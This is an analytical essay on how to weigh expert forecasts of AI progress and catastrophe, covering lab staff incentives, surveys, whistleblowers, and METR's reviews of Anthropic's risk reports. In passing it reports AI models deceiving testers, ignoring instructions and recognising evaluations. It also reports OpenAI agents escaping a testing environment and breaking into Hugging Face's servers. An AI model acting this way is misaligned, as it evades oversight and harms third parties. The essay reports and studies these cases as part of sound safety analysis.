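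The result for a single measure can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. The length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-speed forecast from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

By mid-2026 the authors had raised their overall estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. AI progress had sped up, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including one of those where progress had been slowest. They had predicted that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The February and mid-2026 figures are therefore based on different sets of predictions, which may explain part of the rise.

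In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would start after 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), at the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029. At 70% to 90%, it would start between March and October 2027. The authors doubt that extrapolation because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. In February, their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

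*AI 2027* describes one path that its authors found especially likely, which is different from a median forecast. These percentages therefore don't show that the authors were too optimistic by 10% to 35%, though people often read them that way. Suppose forecasters give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 48% later or never. They might well set a scenario in 2027, the most likely single year, even though they think there is a 75% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year and their median is 2029.

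The authors' separate *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave probabilities for when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the leading company's best engineer, but faster and cheaper. Taylor gives its rough median as 2028. In the scenario, that system arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Arrival at the start of 2028 would mean that progress had run at about 70% of the scenario's pace, and arrival at the end of that year would mean about 51%. A measured pace of 65% falls within that range and 70% to 90% is somewhat faster, so the authors' forecast has so far been about right or a little too cautious.

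They have revised their forecasts repeatedly since, moving their dates later during 2025. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that Amodei's and Metaculus's forecasts also moved to later dates between 2025 and 2026. Everyone in its sample who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 then chose an earlier date. If inside information were decisive, we would expect people with access to it to change direction first. FutureSearch groups the forecasts into four dates, which is too coarse to tell who moved first, but there is no sign in the data that Amodei saw the slowdown or the acceleration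 coming when outsiders didn't.

Other former staff disagree with Kokotajlo and with one another. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take a decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he compared their effect on programming to an earthquake. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thought in 2025 that AI able to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor judged this forecast likely false. Karpathy's forecast was too slow and Brundage's was probably too fast, so former lab staff do not all err in the same direction.

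### Industry respondents on the LEAP panel

LEAP lets us compare people in the industry with academics without relying on famous quotations. AI company employees' forecasts mostly don't differ from those of professors, as they should if working in AI companies gave people important information about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute found not many more differences between the panel's professions than chance would produce, and no sign that AI company employees were systematically more optimistic.

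This is weaker evidence about frontier lab staff than it looks, because the comparison used all 76 industry respondents and only 20 of them worked at leading AI companies. The institute counted Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as one of those companies. A separate analysis of the 20 would still detect only large differences. If half of the experts overall gave a forecast above some figure, about 15 of the 20 would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

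Many of LEAP's questions were also about 2030 or 2040, and seeing models a few months early should make little difference to forecasts that far out. A better test would compare the groups' accuracy on questions that resolve within six or 12 months. The institute plans to score the groups as questions resolve. Until then, LEAP's results are a reason to doubt that industry experience in general changes long-range forecasts, but they don't show whether direct access to unreleased models improves short-range ones.

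### What access leaves open

Lab staff see AI at its strongest. Wiblin points out that coding may be what AI does best, because a computer can check automatically whether code works, and companies can train models on the result. Companies have also concentrated their effort on coding. An engineer who hands a day's programming to a model may conclude that models will soon do other office work too. But in experiments Wiblin describes, AI managers struggled to run a real café and a shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Even in AI research, coding is a shrinking part of people's work.

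Forecasts about society depend on even more things that lab staff can't see early, including what legislators and regulators will do. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Three months later Musk endorsed a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that past trends implied. None of these forecasts has resolved. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the effect on jobs would depend partly on policy, and that regulation could determine whether new cures reached people in five years or thirty.

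The errors in *AI 2027* follow the same pattern. It did fairly well on revenue and the growth of computing power. Its biggest numerical error was in how much public attention AI would get. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, but by mid-2026 its authors saw no sign of this.

Lab staff have some evidence that outsiders lack about whether AI systems will stay under control. They can learn weeks before anyone else that a model deceived its testers or ignored an instruction. But this evidence concerns today's models, and staff can't run the same tests on a much more capable model that nobody has built.

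For this reason a failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader sees a 20% chance that current training methods will fail on much more powerful systems. Suppose also that a current model has a 95% chance of passing a safety test if the methods will keep working, and an 80% chance if they will eventually fail. A pass lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to only about 17%, while a failure raises it to 50%. As long as most models pass whether or not the methods will last, a pass is weak evidence.

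In the March 2025 talk, Amodei said it wasn't safe to assume that AI systems would do exactly what their designers or users wanted. He compared them to people, saying nobody can guarantee that a person will never behave badly in a particular way. Outsiders can learn little from a lab employee's report that a system passed a test, and much more from a report that it failed, if the company allows that report to get out.

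## Pay, self-selection and secrecy in the views of lab staff

Lab employees who see a model early often own shares in the company that built it. They also chose to work there, and they need its permission to describe most of what they see. All of this affects what outsiders hear from them, though not always in the same direction.

### Money and the law

Owning shares gives staff a reason to expect fast progress and to say so. A lab's value depends largely on what investors think its future models will do. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. An employee with most of their savings in the company will probably find good news about the next model easy to believe. Investors can sue over false statements in a share offering, but that does little to discourage researchers from making optimistic forecasts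 on podcasts.

Owning shares in their company may also affect how much danger staff will accept. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outside scientists have very different incentives from company employees. A loss of control over AI would harm both groups, but the outsiders have much less to gain from going faster. Staff could accept a risk without underestimating it, but people who have decided to accept a risk may be tempted to think it is small.

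Lab staff have an incentive to describe models already on sale as safe, because admitting that one is dangerous could help someone who is suing the company, scare off customers or lead a regulator to block a release. Official documents probably have more of this bias than casual remarks, because lawyers read them first.

The direction is less clear for warnings about future models. Some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and bring in regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic does try to shape the rules. A bill it drafted leaked in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. But regulation can also hurt the company that asks for it, and a public frightened enough to demand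 a halt would be bad for every lab.

The most commercially convenient view for a lab is that AI is improving very fast, that today's products are safe, and that the serious danger comes later and calls for careful companies like itself. An honest and worried researcher might believe the same things. Outsiders therefore can't detect bias from the opinion alone and have to look at what the speaker gave up by expressing it.

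### Joining and leaving

People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to want to build it. If 20% of qualified engineers expect AGI within ten years, and they are four times as likely as the others to take a job at a lab, half of the lab's new staff will expect it (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 for the rest). Their agreement would look like inside knowledge, even though they held the view before they joined.

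How self-selection shapes staff views about danger is harder to predict. People who think the danger is negligible may join for the pay or the science, and those who think it is real but manageable may join to reduce it, especially at a company known for safety research. People who think nobody should build such systems will mostly stay away. Labs may therefore employ many moderately worried people but few of the most worried.

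Departures can bias what outsiders hear in either direction. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and that 10 of those 30 resign, along with 7 of the other 70. The share of worried researchers is then 24% among the 83 who remain and 59% among the 17 who left. A poll of current staff would understate how worried the lab's researchers were before the departures, while a journalist who interviewed only former staff would greatly overstate it.

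Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become too capable for people to check directly, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If that is right, resignations haven't removed the worried people from the top of the company. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, or because Anthropic's founders and early employees were unusually worried about AI from the start and have since become senior. Marks gave no figures, so readers can't tell how strong the pattern is or which explanation is correct.

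Colleagues also influence each other. This doesn't push estimates up or down in general, but it makes agreement among them less informative. Evan Hubinger and Marks are an example. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. In November 2025 he posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a public adaptation of a document written for Anthropic staff. In it he thanks 19 people for discussions and comments, including Marks. When the two issued similar warnings ten months later, they had already been discussing the subject for some time.

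### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A statement against the speaker's interest is more credible because people rarely make one unless they believe it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab employee privately considers the danger serious. The employee then issues a warning that also makes the company's technology sound impressive. If 50% of employees who consider the danger serious would issue that warning, and 30% of those who don't, the reader should become 62.5% confident that the employee means it. Now suppose the warning would instead harm the employee's interests, so that only 20% of those who consider the danger serious would issue it, and 2% of those who don't. The reader's confidence should then be 91%.

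However, this arithmetic only helps show whether an expert is sincere. People have made large sacrifices for predictions that failed. When an expert gives up money to make a warning, outsiders have one less reason to distrust the expert, but they still have to ask what the expert knows.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was costly. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning could have reduced their value because it criticised both companies.

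By the next day his post had over 115 million views, and an audience that large could be useful to anyone who wants to write or campaign. But that much attention would have been hard to predict, and he was certain to lose the shares, so it seems safe to conclude that he meant what he said.

Coxon's warning contained little new evidence about the technology. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He also said that models now know when people are testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had already listed the possible extent of this awareness among the limitations of its safety case. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure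 on them, not fake. Outsiders don't need secret information to assess his explanation for why researchers carry on despite seeing the hazards, which is that they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Coxon's most useful claim was that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If so, the labs' public statements understate how worried their leaders are, whereas the critics allege that they overstate it. Axios gives this some support, reporting that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months.

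People may also soften their figures even when they have no employer to please. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%. The second figure had no time limit, so the two may be partly compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would have underestimated his concern.

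### Hubinger's figure and what it can't show

Hubinger agreed with Coxon's post in a reply, and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade as more than 10%. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hubinger therefore gave more than twice the probability to a far worse outcome in about a seventh of the time. GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried that AI might soon start to improve itself.

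Parts of this fit Anthropic's commercial interests well, since they present current products as low-risk and future ones as enormously powerful. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. That is awkward coming from the person in charge of the work, since Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. His 2025 post also makes a marketing motive less likely. In it, he called most current models fairly well aligned and said he remained very worried about future ones, and he first wrote it for colleagues, not customers or investors.

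Hubinger is therefore probably sincere, and he has better access than almost anyone to evidence about how Anthropic's models behave. But his estimate depends mainly on systems that don't exist yet, and he has no published record of scored forecasts on comparable questions. The Next Web stresses that this is his personal estimate, not a company forecast. Many serious researchers give much lower figures.

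Some earlier warnings from former staff have been wrong about timing. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. One false alarm is weak evidence about the other warnings, and nobody has counted how many lab staff have made, so outsiders can't work out how often they come true.

Readers can learn even less about probabilities from open letters. The best known is a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in 2023. Its signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The statement committed the companies to nothing, so their leaders gave up little by signing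 it.

No published survey with a known response rate appears to cover frontier lab staff's views on catastrophe. The nearest substitute is LEAP, but only about 3.5% of the people on its industry list had taken part when the first paper came out, and most of its industry respondents don't work at frontier labs. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, but on other subjects. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, and The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes questions about their work with AI, not about its dangers.

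Without such a survey, nobody outside the labs can say whether Hubinger's estimate is typical. Three Anthropic researchers went public in the same week, but they were self-selected. An anonymous poll would be cheap, and much more informative if the organisers reported how many people they asked and how many refused.

### Staff polls as safety evidence

Labs also use their employees' judgement as formal evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of how well the model could work by itself had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a poll of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the poll worked.

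The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even a unanimous "unlikely" would therefore have left open a substantial chance that the model was, or soon would be, good enough to do the job.

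At first, 11 participants chose the lowest answer and five gave others. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

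Following up only the alarming answers can bias a poll even if nobody applies any pressure. If a fifth of the 11 reassuring answers were also misunderstandings, about two more people would have changed their answers if asked. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the wording of the survey, which began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

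The small sample is another weakness. If one in six of the company's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

Staff may simply be bad at judging how much AI helps their work. Apparently the same 16 people estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. In a wider survey on AI and the value of people's work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspected this was because they remembered earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. Surveys about productivity may therefore exaggerate what a model can do, although a survey designed to rule out danger may understate it.

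METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In this case, evidence from outside the company supported the conclusion more strongly than the opinions of staff with early access did.

### What METR found in the August report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It claimed that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, without the company knowing, was "very unlikely". The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is not an independent check.

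In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

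The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR thought that outsiders who read the public version carefully would therefore be too reassured about monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing criticism it could have blocked. But vetoes can still distort the public record if companies use them on other reviews, particularly reviews that nobody knows exist. Anthropic reduced this problem for the review of the February report by letting METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people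 would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

In November METR published a closer review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

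This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see its main conclusions about risk without most of the evidence behind them. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work.

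### Who can speak

Confidentiality terms stop staff from publishing most technical details, and some companies have also tried to restrict the opinions staff can express. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and after press coverage OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

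The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address it. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It doesn't give staff a general right to tell journalists or outside evaluators what they know, and a broad worry about superintelligence in ten years might not count as a specific danger.

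OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a dispute over these limits. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had parted ways with them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

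The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account from the company's (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

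Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a reasonable rule while doing important safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who cause trouble. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. The three researchers also feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues who can't tell what the rules allow will probably avoid even permitted disagreement.

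Restrictions on what lab staff can say change what outsiders should conclude from their silence. The table uses invented probabilities for a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's models are dangerous.

| | Someone warns if danger is real | Someone warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff can speak freely | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% | 3% |
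| Staff risk their jobs | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% | 16% |

Silence from staff who can speak freely is very reassuring, because at least one of them would probably have spoken up about a real danger. When staff risk their jobs by speaking up, readers should expect silence about 90% of the time, and it barely changes their beliefs. The rare warning counts for slightly more, since few people would take that risk without a reason. A company that punishes disclosure can therefore no longer reassure people by pointing out that its employees aren't complaining.

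Confidentiality also keeps detail out of the warnings that staff do make public. An employee can usually post a probability of extinction, but not the test results, internal documents or training plans that influenced it. Axios took the September warnings seriously but conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". Readers of a figure like Hubinger's can't tell how much comes from evidence they haven't seen and how much from arguments that had been public for years.

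## The case for discounting other expert groups, and the replies

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, security officials seldom publish a probability, and many lab staff own shares in the companies they describe. Preferring these three groups makes sense only if the alternatives are worse. The main alternatives are machine learning researchers outside the leading labs, independent AI safety researchers, economists, and a few famous scientists and commentators. Each has a weakness, but the favoured groups share most of these weaknesses.

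### Machine learning researchers

The best-known evidence of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad the results will be. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Company researchers also publish at these conferences, so the surveys are an imperfect guide to what academics think.

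In 2022, 738 people took part in the survey, about 17% of those asked. The next round had 2,778 respondents, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called it the largest survey of its kind. The fourth round, in December 2024, had more than 1,000. AI Impacts published its results in September 2026. The timing was unfortunate, because the median respondent had expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054.

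On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of fluids such as air and water can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that OpenAI's solution covers the versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, but most people who refer to the problem mean the versions without one. The Clay Mathematics Institute nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled". Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers' forecast therefore looks far too slow whether or not Navier–Stokes counts as solved.

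Other people's forecasts were also too slow. The table includes the 17 forecasters who answered the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

| Who | Forecast for a Millennium problem | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI conference authors, December 2024 | Median about 2054 | A problem of that kind |
| LEAP's experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | AI solves it or substantially helps |
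| Metaculus forecasters | Median December 2035 | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result |
| Head of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | A year to a year and a half | His company, working with mathematicians, solves it |

The conference authors expected to wait about 30 years, and the wait was 21 months, but a median date doesn't show how likely they thought an early solution was. A researcher who gave even odds by 2054, and thought the chance of a solution was the same in every year until one came, would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 7%. The result therefore favours LEAP's experts over the conference authors by less than 2 to 1, although their median dates were some 17 years apart.

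The lab leader, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, came closest. He said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and a rival company solved it 20 months later. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Distrust of such talk made people less accurate this time, though it is usually sensible, as Elon Musk's forecasts show.

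A better reason to discount the AI Impacts results is how much they depend on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 survey, reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Both dates also moved a lot in a single year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

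The dates also depend on the analysts. Respondents gave a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement calls. A result such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore depends on the question asked and the statistical method as well as on what researchers believe.

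Wording had less effect on estimates of risk. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. When asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was 14.4% on another version, which was limited to the next 100 years. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean far above the median, so a writer could accurately report the result of the first version as either 5% or 16%.

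Some critics object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey that showed whether researchers were concerned about extinction. Van Erven is right that two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different events. But naming one mechanism would have excluded all the others, and that alone would have lowered the estimates.

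In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" They did so partly to learn whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represented AI researchers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because somebody who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass disinformation might well name disinformation. The team also said that the value of the answers did not lie in their predictive power, so the answers can't replace a forecast.

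The researchers who reply to such surveys may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, while others suspect they include too many who are worried. In the 2023 results reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a forum discussion that the true share would be around 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. He thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, though they could compare only groups they could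 identify beforehand.

Even a severe bias would probably leave a fifth of AI researchers seeing a substantial danger. They understand how the systems work, and a professor without shares in a lab has less money at stake than the lab's own staff. Their views should therefore carry some weight on questions such as how hard AI is to control, although neither advantage has made them good at predicting dates.

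### Independent safety researchers

AI safety researchers at universities and nonprofits have usually thought about catastrophe for longer than anyone else. The argument for discounting their forecasts is that most of them chose the work because they were already worried. The XPT's experts, for instance, were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup.

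*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* is a recent example. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times what the conference authors had given for a similar outcome. They also gave even odds of AGI by 2033. A reader pointed out that people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

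Choosing to attend a talk may be enough to produce a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event where the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the talks, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' 5%. But the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered answer ranges, and AI had improved during the more than two years between the two surveys.

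The safety researchers may still be right. People who think cancer is a serious problem are more likely to become cancer researchers, and they are right about cancer. But anyone can check that by counting cancer deaths, without relying on the researchers' agreement, whereas there is nothing to count yet for AI catastrophe. If almost everyone in the field would be worried whether or not the danger was real, their worry is weak evidence. It would be more informative if a safety researcher became much less worried after years of study, or if a sceptic became much more worried.

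If fear makes people exaggerate what AI can do, worried people's near-term forecasts should be too high. The best test of this so far is the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks, and their larger misses were mostly underestimates. They forecast a top score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the actual top score was 72.6%. They also underestimated scores on the Cybench hacking test, and they underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by about half.

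They did less well at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of how much its models could contribute to several kinds of harm. Respondents forecast whether each rating would rise during 2025, and their median probabilities were 60% for cyber security, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions can't show much about skill, but overall the respondents expected too little danger.

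The respondents' general outlook may have made their Cybench forecast less accurate. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this helped make the forecast too low. A few respondents were also careless, forecasting scores on a test of machine learning research above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible.

The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who thinks the world is badly unprepared for advanced AI, also underestimated AI progress. In August 2026 the blogger checked ten predictions made in January and concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was furthest ahead of the predictions. AI was still nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which the blogger had given about a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year.

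These results are reasonable evidence against the claim that worried people overrate AI. They don't show that worried people are right about extinction, just as a good record on elections doesn't show that a superforecaster is right about it. The AI Digest respondents were also not a sample of professional safety researchers.

### Economists

Economists usually find that new technologies take decades to spread. A critic can say that relying on this history makes them bad judges of AI, because earlier machines could not do general mental work or help design their successors. Economists also have no special knowledge of what the next models will be able to do.

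A 2026 study helps separate these complaints. The researchers asked economists and four other groups to forecast American GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation and wealth inequality. The other groups were made up of 27 people from the AI industry, 24 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists qualified if they were well known, or if they had a doctorate and either several hundred citations or a post at a leading institution. The researchers also invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics. They sent about 2,200 invitations for the industry group, and little more than 1% of the people invited ended up in it.

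Participants gave one forecast assuming rapid AI progress, another without that assumption, and the probability of rapid progress. The researchers use two imaginary forecasters to show why they asked for all three. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects annual growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, which averages to 4.4%. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%, which averages to about 2.8%. If the second forecaster accepted the first one's 40% and changed nothing else, the average would rise to 3.8%, so about two-thirds of the gap between their growth forecasts comes from their disagreement over how likely rapid AI progress is.

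An outsider can use economists' forecasts in the same way, relying on them for how rapid AI progress would affect growth and jobs and on someone else for how likely that progress is. On LEAP, replacing the economists' forecasts of AI progress with those of computer scientists would make little difference, because the two groups' forecasts were similar.

Some evidence suggests that people disagree less about the effects of AI progress than about how fast it will happen. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. The staff expected AI to take over far more of their own work than the other adults did. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the same link holds for economists, expecting faster progress would raise their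 unemployment forecasts a good deal.

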